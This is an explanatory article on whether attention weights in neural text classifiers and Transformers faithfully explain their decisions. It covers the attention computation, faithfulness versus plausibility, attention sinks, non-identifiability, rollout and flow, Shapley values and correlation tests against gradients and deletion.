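# Do attention weights faithfully explain the decisions of learned models?

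## How attention weights are computed and what a faithful explanation is

Attention is a computation inside a neural network that takes a weighted average of many inputs. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so each weight is one input's share of the average. Text classifiers, large language models and some robot controllers use attention. The network computes these weights whenever it runs, so anyone with access to the model can colour the inputs by weight and get something that resembles a list of reasons. The question is whether the coloured inputs show what actually produced the output.

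*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) opens with a film review that calls the film a waste of time. A trained classifier scores the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and its attention weights highlight the word "waste". The highlighting alone does not establish that this word caused the low score.

The dispute began when Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights in such classifiers agree only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights often leave the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the verdict depends on what one means by an explanation, and that weights substituted by researchers do not come from a trained model. Most of the argument since then has been about explanations of single decisions, which Bibal, Cardon and colleagues call "local"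 in their survey *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), rather than general accounts of how a model behaves.

### From words to a weighted average

Attention in its present form comes from machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded each sentence as a single vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and their output got much worse as sentences grew longer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a network that keeps one vector per source word and computes a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. The weights looked sensible. For example, when the system translated "the man" as "l'homme", it gave weight to both English words while producing the article, whose form in French depends on the noun that follows.

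A classifier for film reviews works in much the same way. An encoder first turns each word into a vector $h_i$, called the word's hidden state. In Jain and Wallace's main experiments, the encoder is a bidirectional recurrent network, which processes the text once forwards and once backwards and joins the two results at each word.

The network then gives each state a score by comparing it with a query, a vector that stands for what the computation needs at that point. In question answering the query encodes the question. In plain classification there is no second text, so the query is a vector that the network learned in training, or drops out altogether. Two score functions are common. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the additive score,

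$$e_i = w^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q),$$

in which training sets the vector $w$ and the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The other is the scaled dot product of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models:

$$e_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the key of input $i$, a vector that the network computes from the input's state to compare with the query, and $d_k$ is the number of components in the key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the components of the query and key are like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the 64 components that Vaswani and colleagues used, scores of around 8 or -8 would then be common without the division. Scores that large put nearly all the weight on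 one input, and the network then learns very slowly.

Softmax, the next step, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}.$$

Finally the network averages the values, a further set of vectors that it computes from the states (in the simplest recurrent models the states themselves serve as values), and an output layer converts the average into a prediction:

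$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c),$$

where $\theta$ holds the weights of the output layer and $\sigma$ is, for a yes-or-no decision, the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A small example with invented numbers shows how scores lead to a prediction. Suppose a review has three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Each value is a single number, negative for evidence of a bad review, and the output layer passes that number to the logistic function unchanged.

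| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | −6 | −3.99 |
| sleep | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | −2 | −0.49 |
| movie | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | −4.48 |

(The last column uses the unrounded weights.) The logistic function turns −4.48 into about 0.01, which is as firmly negative as in the real case. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give identical weights. Wider differences change the weights considerably, and scores of 4, 2 and 0 give 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so "movie" keeps its 9% although it contributes nothing to the result.

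### Heads, layers and mixed states

The recurrent classifier produces one weight per word, few enough for a reader to take in at a glance. A Transformer produces far more because every position in its self-attention layers has its own query, so a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) yields $n \times n$ weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and the layer joins their results. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads in each of six encoder layers. For a film review of 179 tokens, the average length in Jain and Wallace's data, an encoder of that size would compute about 1.5 million weights, while Jain and Wallace's classifier computes 179.

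So a Transformer has no single attention weight on "waste". Anyone who uses the weights as an explanation has to pick a layer, a head and a query position, or average over them, and that choice affects the explanation. Part of the computation also isn't reflected in the weights, because each layer adds its input to the result of its attention step (a residual connection) and then passes every position through a small network.

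A second difficulty, even in the simple classifier, is that each weight applies to an encoded state, and the state at a word's position also contains information about other words. Bahdanau and colleagues, who introduced the method, noted that each of their vectors contains information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words. A weight of 0.67 at the position of "waste" may therefore reflect the phrase "what a waste of time", or something earlier in the review that the recurrent network retained.

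Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer Transformer from Google and a standard text encoder of the time. For 21,723 tokens, they computed how strongly the state at each position responded to small changes in every input token, and expressed each response as a share of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor in 30% of cases. Even so, a simple learned mapping could recover 93% of the original tokens from their last-layer states. The token label under a weight in a heat map therefore usually identifies the right position, but it is a poor guide to which tokens' information the state holds.

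Much of the literature does not examine the step from encoded vectors to input words. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of an encoded vector, and *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) likewise gives the textbook view that weights directly indicate how important each feature vector is. Applying this to an input word such as "waste" requires the further assumption, stated in *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), that the weight at a word's position faithfully measures that word's importance for the decision.

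### Faithful and plausible explanations

Later work mostly follows the definitions of plausibility and faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A plausible explanation may not be faithful at all. For example, a system can learn from human examples to write fluent reasons for a classifier's outputs that have no connection to how the classifier produced them. In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

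The highlighted "waste" is a highly plausible explanation, but its plausibility is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in faithfulness tests, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. An explanation that helps users make better decisions may also be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, yet every explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to attention, even though it is part of the network, because they think the claim that a mechanism is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other.

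There is evidence that attention weights can seem sensible to people without being faithful. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), human raters found the weights of a model with specially trained attention sensible 93.3% of the time, against 87.9% without the special training. But finding the most influential word using those weights took about 17 tries on average, more than with a random baseline. *ICE* (2026) finds no correlation (below 0.04 in absolute value) between faithfulness scores and human agreement for newer language models, including DeepSeek and Mistral, on a set of sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that mattered.

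The definition makes a network's "reasoning process" sound clearer than it is. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a single model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if it reasons about them similarly. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Without this third assumption, a heat map could hardly be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and independence looks doubtful for language because "not" and "good" do not contribute separately to the meaning of "not good".

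Each assumption also allows a single counterexample to refute a method. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it must lose information and will diverge from the computation on some inputs. A yes-or-no standard would then fail every method. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose degrees of faithfulness, which researchers would establish for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. The figures in *ICE* give some support to this approach. On a scale where 50% is roughly chance, the attention weights of a Llama 3.2 model score 53% on short film-review sentences and 86% on the sentence pairs.

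Later theory defines degrees of faithfulness more precisely. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), the degree depends on how similarity between the explanation and the model is measured, which interventions are tried (changes to the input or the computation, made to see their effects) and how the results are summarised. The right choices depend on the use, and some safety uses may require perfect faithfulness on some inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) likewise defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance for error. These definitions don't show that a given test measures what it should, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats validating such tests as an open problem.

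### Gradients and deletion tests

Nearly all the evidence about attention relies on one of two importance measures. One is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Automatic differentiation computes it for all inputs in a single backward pass. In the three-word example, with the attention weights held fixed, the output's gradient with respect to each value is the word's weight times the slope of the logistic function, which gives 0.0074 for "waste", 0.0027 for "sleep" and 0.0010 for "movie". These gradients are proportional to the weights. In a real network, the path from word to output also runs through the encoder, so the gradients can differ from those proportions. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish this sensitivity from saliency, the effect that the actual input has on the prediction. Multiplying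 the gradient by the input gives an estimate of saliency, which is zero for "movie" because its value is 0. The gradients in the example are all small because the logistic function is nearly flat once the output is close to 0. Integrated gradients, a refinement of the method, deals with such flat regions by averaging gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input.

A deletion test removes or masks an input, runs the model again and records the change in the output. Removing "waste" from the example, with the other states held fixed, raises the output from 0.01 to 0.19, while removing "movie" hardly changes it. Researchers also use deletion to check a ranking from another source, such as attention. They remove the top-ranked inputs, which should change the output, or keep only those inputs, which should preserve it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using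 Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models that delete whole sentences from a prompt and track how quickly the original answer loses probability. As Bastings and Filippova point out, a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this in its definition, which counts only interventions of a kind that the model's training prepared it for. Results also depend on the method of removal. In *ICE*, outright deletion gives higher faithfulness scores on short passages than a second way of altering the text, but lower scores on long passages for most models.

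### Four claims about what attention explains

"Attention explains the decision" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply depends partly on which meaning is intended. Someone who wants a plausible account need not insist that it be the only possible one, but someone who wants to know how far each word was responsible for the output has reason to worry if quite different weights would work equally well.

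The most modest claim is about where a layer read its information from. The weights are sufficient evidence for this claim because the layer used exactly these numbers to compute its average. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept attention as partial transparency in this sense. But the claim covers only the encoded states in one layer and head. Extending it to input words requires measuring what those states contain, as Brunner and colleagues did for BERT.

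People who show heat maps usually make a stronger claim, that the highlighted inputs mattered to the output. Bastings and Filippova found that showing this was most often the goal in the literature, stated or not, and that the implied reader was a model developer. Testing the claim requires measuring how changes in the input affect the output, so the weights would have to rank inputs much as deletion tests or gradients do, over many texts and preferably with more than one way of removing words. Bastings and Filippova conclude that if gradients and deletion are the standard, a developer might as well use them directly, and a gradient takes only one extra pass through the network.

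Explaining why the model gave one output rather than another requires the direction of each input's effect as well as its size, ideally measured on the difference between the two outputs. Attention weights don't show direction, because they are never negative and the review classifier uses the same set of weights to compute the score whichever way the decision goes. In the example, changing the value of "waste" from −6 to +6 while leaving all three weights alone raises the output from 0.01 to 0.97, yet the heat map would be identical for the negative and positive verdicts. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) makes the correct sign a condition of faithfulness and criticises earlier tests of attention for checking only the size.

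Finally, someone may want to know what would have changed the decision. An answer predicts how the model would respond to a different input, so it can be checked by changing the input and running the model again. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds a general test on this idea. An observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. The test was designed for explanations that language models write about themselves, but it doesn't require explanations to be in words. Attention weights are at a disadvantage here because the network computes new ones for every input. Removing "waste" from the example raises the attention weight of "sleep" from 0.24 to 0.73 even though its score stays the same, and in a recurrent network or a Transformer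 the scores would change too.

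## What mathematics shows about the meaning of a weight

Mathematics can settle part of the dispute over attention without experiments. An attention head outputs the weighted average $c = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$, and algebra shows how much a reader can infer from the weights $\alpha_i$ and how much also depends on the values $v_i$ or on the rest of the network. Each of these results rests on assumptions, some of which do not hold for the networks people use.

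### Weight and contribution

Input $i$ adds its weight times its value vector, $\alpha_i v_i$, to the average. If two inputs have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and value vectors of lengths 0.1 and 2, the first adds a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.4. A heat map of the weights would colour the first input four times as strongly, although the second adds a vector five times as long. Weights can stand in for contributions when the value vectors have similar lengths, which depends on the network.

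Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT. In a Transformer, each head multiplies its average by a further matrix $W^O$ before the layer adds up the heads. Because this step is linear, one can just as well apply it to each value beforehand, and the head's output becomes

$$y = \sum_i \alpha_i f(x_i), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O,$$

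where $x_i$ is the state at position $i$, and $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value. Their norm-based analysis scores each input by the length (norm) of its whole term, $\lVert \alpha_i f(x_i) \rVert$, instead of by $\alpha_i$.

Over 992 Wikipedia sequences, the lengths of $f(x)$ within a head typically varied by about 22% around their mean. In one head of the second layer they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. BERT also gives common words short vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). The correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06, so one can't tell from the weights that BERT discounts common words.

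Kobayashi and colleagues also applied the method to a German-to-English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest score, using either weights or lengths, and compared the pairs with reference alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. This is weak evidence about faithfulness, because reference alignments record which words correspond in the two languages, and a network could translate correctly without relying on those correspondences.

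Length is also an incomplete measure, because long contributions can cancel. Two inputs with weights of 0.5 and values of 2 and −2 each make a contribution of length 1, but their weighted average is 0. In a one-layer classifier, multiplying each contribution by the output weights $\theta$ solves this problem by giving signed numbers that add up exactly to the score before the logistic function, like the −3.99, −0.49 and 0.00 of the three-word review. In a deep network, the later layers are not linear, so the contributions don't add up to the output in this way.

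### Attention sinks

The largest gap between weight and contribution in BERT occurs at the separator, a special token that marks the end of each passage. Separators receive very large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that they contribute little because their vectors are short where their weights are large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A position that receives a large weight but adds little to the output is called an attention sink.

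Softmax makes sinks useful. A head's weights sum to 1 even when the text contains nothing relevant to what the head computes, so the weight has to go somewhere. Let $s$ be the weight of a sink whose value is close to zero, and let $\beta_i$ be the shares of the other inputs among themselves. Then

$$c = (1-s)\sum_{i \neq \text{sink}} \beta_i v_i + s\,v_{\text{sink}} \approx (1-s)\sum_{i \neq \text{sink}} \beta_i v_i.$$

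The sink scales down the head's output without changing the proportions among the other inputs. At $s = 0.9$, the output is a tenth of what it would be without the sink. Kobayashi and colleagues credit the idea to Clark and colleagues, who suggested that attention to the separator is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing. The short vectors support this reading. In the translation model, the end-of-sentence marker also had heavy weight and short vectors.

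A sink can still affect the average. Changing its weight and leaving the other weights alone barely moves the average, because the sink's value is near zero. But if the sink is deleted, softmax redistributes its 90% to the remaining inputs, and the average becomes ten times as large. Whether the sink looks irrelevant or decisive therefore depends on the intervention, and its large weight corresponds to the effect of deleting it.

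Kobayashi and colleagues suggest designing attention so that it can collect almost nothing without such a token. One simple way is to add a constant to the denominator of softmax:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{1 + \sum_k \exp(e_k)}.$$

Adding 1 to the softmax denominator is equivalent to including an extra input whose score and value are both zero. The weights of the real inputs can then add up to anything below 1. Three inputs with scores of −3 would each get a weight of 0.33 from the ordinary softmax but only 0.04 from this one. A head can therefore contribute little without putting most of its weight on a separator token, and its low total weight reflects this. The weights still don't show the lengths of the value vectors, which also affect the head's output.

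### For or against the output

Using the values seems to supply the direction that the weights lack, since each contribution has a sign. But the sign of a contribution can differ from the sign of the effect that a deletion test measures. If input $i$ disappears and the other scores and values stay the same, the average changes by

$$c_{\text{without } i} - c = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(c - v_i).$$

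When the values are single numbers, removing an input lowers the average if its value $v_i$ is above the average of all inputs and raises it if $v_i$ is below. In the three-word review, "sleep" has a value of −2 and contributes −0.49, which counts towards a bad review. Yet removing it lowers the average from −4.48 to −5.28 and makes the verdict more negative, because −2 is milder than the average and "sleep" was diluting the effect of "waste". Both results are correct, since the contribution is the word's part of the sum, not the change in the network's output when the word is deleted.

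The most heavily weighted input can also work against the model's decision. Suppose one word has a weight of 0.6 and a value of −1, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a value of −10. The average is −4.6. If the first word is removed, the second gets all the weight and the average falls to −10. A heat map would show the first word as the main reason for a negative verdict, even though it made the verdict less negative. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* checks for such cases by removing the top-ranked input and counting a violation if the model becomes more confident in its original answer. Raw attention weights do badly on this test.

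### Different weights with the same output

A further result concerns whether the output depends on having these particular weights. Suppose a head averages $n$ inputs whose values have $d$ components. Changing each weight by an amount $\delta_i$ leaves a valid set of weights with the same average if

$$\sum_i \delta_i = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \delta_i v_i = 0,$$

provided that no weight becomes negative. The first condition is one equation and the second is $d$ equations, one per component. With more than $d+1$ inputs there are more unknowns than equations, so some non-zero change satisfies both. Any multiple of that change does so as well. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough multiple keeps them all positive.

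The smallest case has three inputs with the values 1, 2 and 3. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to their weights keeps the total weight and the weighted average the same, since 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. For example, adding 0.2 times this change to the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and both sets produce an average of 2. The middle input goes from the highest weight to the lowest without affecting anything downstream. Other multiples can give it almost any weight between 0 and 1.

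Brunner and colleagues proved the general result for Transformers and called such weights not identifiable, meaning that nobody could work them out from the head's output. BERT's heads have 64-component values, so the result applies to any text longer than 65 tokens. For a film review of 179 tokens, the weights at each query position can change in at least 114 independent directions without altering the output. The proof assumes that the weights can vary freely while the input and values stay fixed. It also requires strictly positive weights, which softmax guarantees, but the weights may have very little room to change if a head puts nearly all its weight on one input.

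For a classifier with a yes-or-no output, the requirement is weaker still if only the prediction has to stay the same. Each value then matters only through the single number it adds to the score, so $d$ is effectively 1, and three words are enough for different weights to give the same prediction. In the three-word review, with values of −6, −2 and 0, the weights that keep the score at −4.48 give "waste" between 0.62 and 0.75 and "sleep" between 0 and 0.38, so "waste" always ranks first. With more words, the weights can vary more, and the ranking may change.

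The network may not be able to produce the alternative weights, because it computes its scores from queries and keys. If keys have $d_k$ components, changing the query can move the $n$ scores in at most $d_k$ independent directions. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) faults the earlier analysis for ignoring how the scores are computed, and argues that the size of the key vector is important in determining whether the weights are identifiable.

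*On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) gives the clearest answer to why identifiability should matter to someone who can read a model's weights directly. It treats a faithful explanation as one that supports statements of the form "if this had been different, the output would have been different". Non-identifiability makes that statement false for some changes to the weights, but it remains true for others. In the small example, moving the weights from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) lowers the average from 2 to 1.6. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that the output required exactly these weights, but it does not show whether a particular change would have mattered.

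Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts from the weights the part that has no effect because it cancels when multiplied by the values, whether or not that part sums to zero. In BERT, effective attention matches the raw weights on texts of fewer than 64 tokens and differs more from them as texts get longer. It also lacks the raw weights' peak on the separator in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that the vectors there are short.

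Effective attention does not have to sum to 1 and can contain negative numbers. For the values 1, 2 and 3 and a weighted average of 2, it is about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), which sums to 0.86. Naim and Asher therefore changed the method so that the result always sums to 1. The result can still contain negative numbers, although they claim to prove that it never does. With values of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which softmax can easily produce, their method gives about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

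Both corrections also have a more basic drawback as records of what a head did, because they give the same result for any two sets of weights with the same average. Naim and Asher's method turns both (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) into a weight of one third on each input. This makes the result unique, as they wanted, but it no longer shows that one head drew mostly on the middle input and the other mostly on the outer two.

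### Rollout and flow through several layers

The analysis so far concerns a single layer. In a deep Transformer, the states that later layers average already mix information from several tokens, so even a perfect account of the last layer would not show how much each input word contributed. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two algorithms that trace attention weights back through the layers to the input tokens.

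Both start by averaging each layer's weights over its heads. They then account for the residual connection by mixing the attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

Attention rollout treats each entry of $A$ as the proportion of information that one position passes to another. It multiplies these proportions along each path through the layers, then adds the products for all paths from a token to a final position to get the total passed between them. Multiplying the layers' matrices together computes all these sums at once.

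An invented example with two tokens and two layers shows the effect. In the second layer, position 1 gives a weight of 0.9 to itself and 0.1 to position 2. In the first layer, position 1 gives the two tokens weights of (0.2, 0.8), and position 2 gives them (0.4, 0.6). After the adjustment for the residual connection, these three rows become (0.95, 0.05), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). Token 2 reaches the final position 1 along two paths, one through position 1 (0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38) and one through position 2 (0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04). The total is 0.42, compared with the weight of 0.1 that the last layer gives to position 2.

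Attention flow treats the same numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A standard maximum-flow algorithm computes the most that can run between the final position and one input token without exceeding any capacity. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. For token 2, the path through position 1 carries 0.4 and the path through position 2 carries 0.05, so the flow is 0.45. The algorithm computes the flow for each token separately and can reuse a pipe's full capacity each time, so the flows need not sum to 1.

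Rollout would trace information exactly, apart from overall scale, in a network whose layers only averaged their input states and added the result to what was already there. Real layers also transform the values, rescale the states and pass each one through a small network. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection, which the varying lengths of BERT's vectors give reason to doubt. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because of these simplifications. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) also limits words such as "influence" to what the rollout matrix encodes, as distinct from how the hidden states actually evolve.

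Neither algorithm uses the value vectors, so both count an attention sink in full at every layer. Rollout also gives the same map whichever output is being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes this limitation for image classifiers, where the map doesn't depend on which class scores highest. Models that generate text from left to right have a further bias toward early tokens, which collect more attention only because they are visible from more positions.

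Even so, rollout and flow can improve on raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. The last layer's raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage was much smaller on a film-review model, where correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

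Flow also takes a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation needed for rollout by 4 and for flow by 16. *AtMan* (2023) dismisses flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, gave attention flow a theoretical justification that raw weights lack. The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players who produced it together. Each player's share is the average amount they add to the payoff when they join, taken over every possible joining order. The method is attractive partly because a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.

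Shapley values depend on the game for which they are computed. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's game, the players are the positions in one layer, such as the input tokens, and a group's payoff is the attention flow that passes through its members. They prove that, except in trivial cases, no game of this kind has raw attention weights or rollout as its Shapley values. For flow, they argue that positions in the same layer have no connections to each other, so blocking one doesn't affect the others. Each player would then add its own flow to the payoff of any group it joins, and that flow would be its Shapley value.

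Two later papers found gaps in this argument. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that positions in one layer can compete for capacity further along the network, even if they aren't directly connected. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, point out that a network can have many maximum flows, and report that this happens often in practice. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the flow only once for the whole network, so a token's share can depend on which maximum flow the algorithm returns.

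The two-token example shows both problems.

| Measure | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight in the last layer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rollout | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Flow, each token separately | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Flow, both tokens together | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value, with flow recomputed for each group | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

When both tokens take part, the total flow is 1, but token 1's share can be anything from 0.55 to 0.65. Recomputing the flow for each group of tokens removes the ambiguity. Token 1 adds 0.65 if it joins first and 0.55 if it joins second, because token 2 has by then used some of the shared capacity. The average, 0.60, is token 1's Shapley value, whereas Abnar and Zuidema's method assigns it 0.65.

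Metzger and colleagues repair the theorem by redefining the payoff as the sum of the tokens' separate flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value, a result they call trivial, since the players in this game no longer interact. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty term to the flow problem so that it has only one solution, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. They also build capacities from gradients as well as attention weights, and one such version did better than earlier methods in most of their tests on text classifiers.

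None of these repairs changes the payoff the players share, which is attention flow. It is computed entirely from attention weights and doesn't include the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that it reflects the model's confidence but not whether the prediction is correct. But when all the flow runs to a single final position, the total is always exactly 1, whether the prediction is confident or uncertain, because the weights at that position sum to 1 and the earlier layers can carry that much. A Shapley value of this game divides the attention fairly, but dividing responsibility for the prediction requires a game whose payoff is the prediction.

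### Explanations derived for a simple model

If one layer of attention is the whole model, it is possible to derive what other importance measures compute and compare them with the weights. For a single head whose query stays fixed, the gradient of the average with respect to the state $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i} = \alpha_i\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x_i} + (v_i - c)\,\frac{\partial e_i}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

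where $v_i$ is a single number for simplicity and $e_i$ is the input's score. The first term in the brackets describes how a change in the state alters the value. The second describes how it alters the score and so shifts weight towards or away from the input. The attention weight multiplies both, so an input with almost no weight usually has a small gradient. A large weight guarantees nothing, as the two terms may be small or may cancel.

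In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) mathematically analyzed a classifier with one layer and several attention heads. The model computes its output by applying a linear layer to the representation of a special classification token, which makes exact formulas possible. They derived formulas for the gradient and for the explanation that LIME would give. LIME removes random sets of words from a text, runs the model on each version and fits a linear formula to the outputs. Both explanations depend on the model's other parameters as well as its attention weights, and Lopardo and colleagues conclude that they capture more useful information than the attention weights do.

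Their opening example shows the difference on a sentiment classifier. All seven methods they compared marked the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that it counted against a positive verdict. Taking either the average or the maximum of the attention weights over the heads ranked "popular" first, but none of the other five methods did. The model's formula partly explains why. Each head's output passes through its own set of output weights before the model adds the heads up, and averaging the attention weights ignores those output weights. The formulas apply only to this architecture, but larger models have all the same parts and more, so the disagreement would be hard to avoid there too.

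Theory can also examine which attention patterns training leads to. Lopardo and colleagues summarise work by Wen and colleagues on Transformers that learn a bracket-matching task, in which every opening bracket needs a closing bracket in the right order. Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary training can arrive at vastly different solutions, which need not follow the intuitive pattern of attending from each closing bracket to its partner. They also showed that a single layer's attention pattern can be "nearly randomized" while the model remains highly accurate. Lopardo and colleagues cite a similar result for models that learn the topics of texts, which came close to the lowest possible error with uniform attention because other parts of the network compensated.

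These results concern different networks, each of which uses its own weights to compute its averages, whereas non-identifiability concerns alternative weights inside one fixed network. They show that a network's method can't be inferred from its attention pattern alone. A clear line of attention between matching brackets would not prove that the network solves the task by matching them, and a layer without any visible pattern may belong to a network that makes no mistakes.

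## Tests that compare weights with gradients and with removing inputs

Algebra shows that an input can have a large attention weight and little effect on the output, but it can't show how often this happens in trained networks. To find out, researchers rank a trained model's inputs by attention weight, rank them again by gradient or by how much the output changes when each input is removed, and check how well the rankings match.

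### Jain and Wallace's correlations

Jain and Wallace made this comparison for twelve tasks. Seven were yes-or-no classifications of texts such as film reviews, tweets about drug side effects and hospital discharge summaries. Four were question answering, and one was judging whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used two encoders, a BiLSTM (a common type of bidirectional recurrent network) and an averaging encoder, which transforms each word's vector separately, so no word's state contains information about its neighbours.

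They computed the gradient for every word while holding the attention weights fixed. Separately, they deleted each word in turn and recorded the change in the output. To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. If $C$ pairs are in the same order and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

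$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. In the three-word review, attention, gradients and deletion all rank "waste" above "sleep" and "sleep" above "movie", so every $\tau$ is 1. If deletion swapped "sleep" and "movie", two of the three word pairs would still be in the same order as in the attention ranking, and $\tau$ between attention and deletion would be 0.33.

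| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Anemia (discharge summaries) | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
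| bAbI 2 (questions needing two facts) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

(The first four rows are averages for one of the two classes. Averages for the other class differ by less than 0.1.)

A $\tau$ of 0.40 means that about 70% of word pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. For the BiLSTM on 20 Newsgroups, only 54% are. $\tau$ also varies widely between texts, with a standard deviation of 0.21 on SST.

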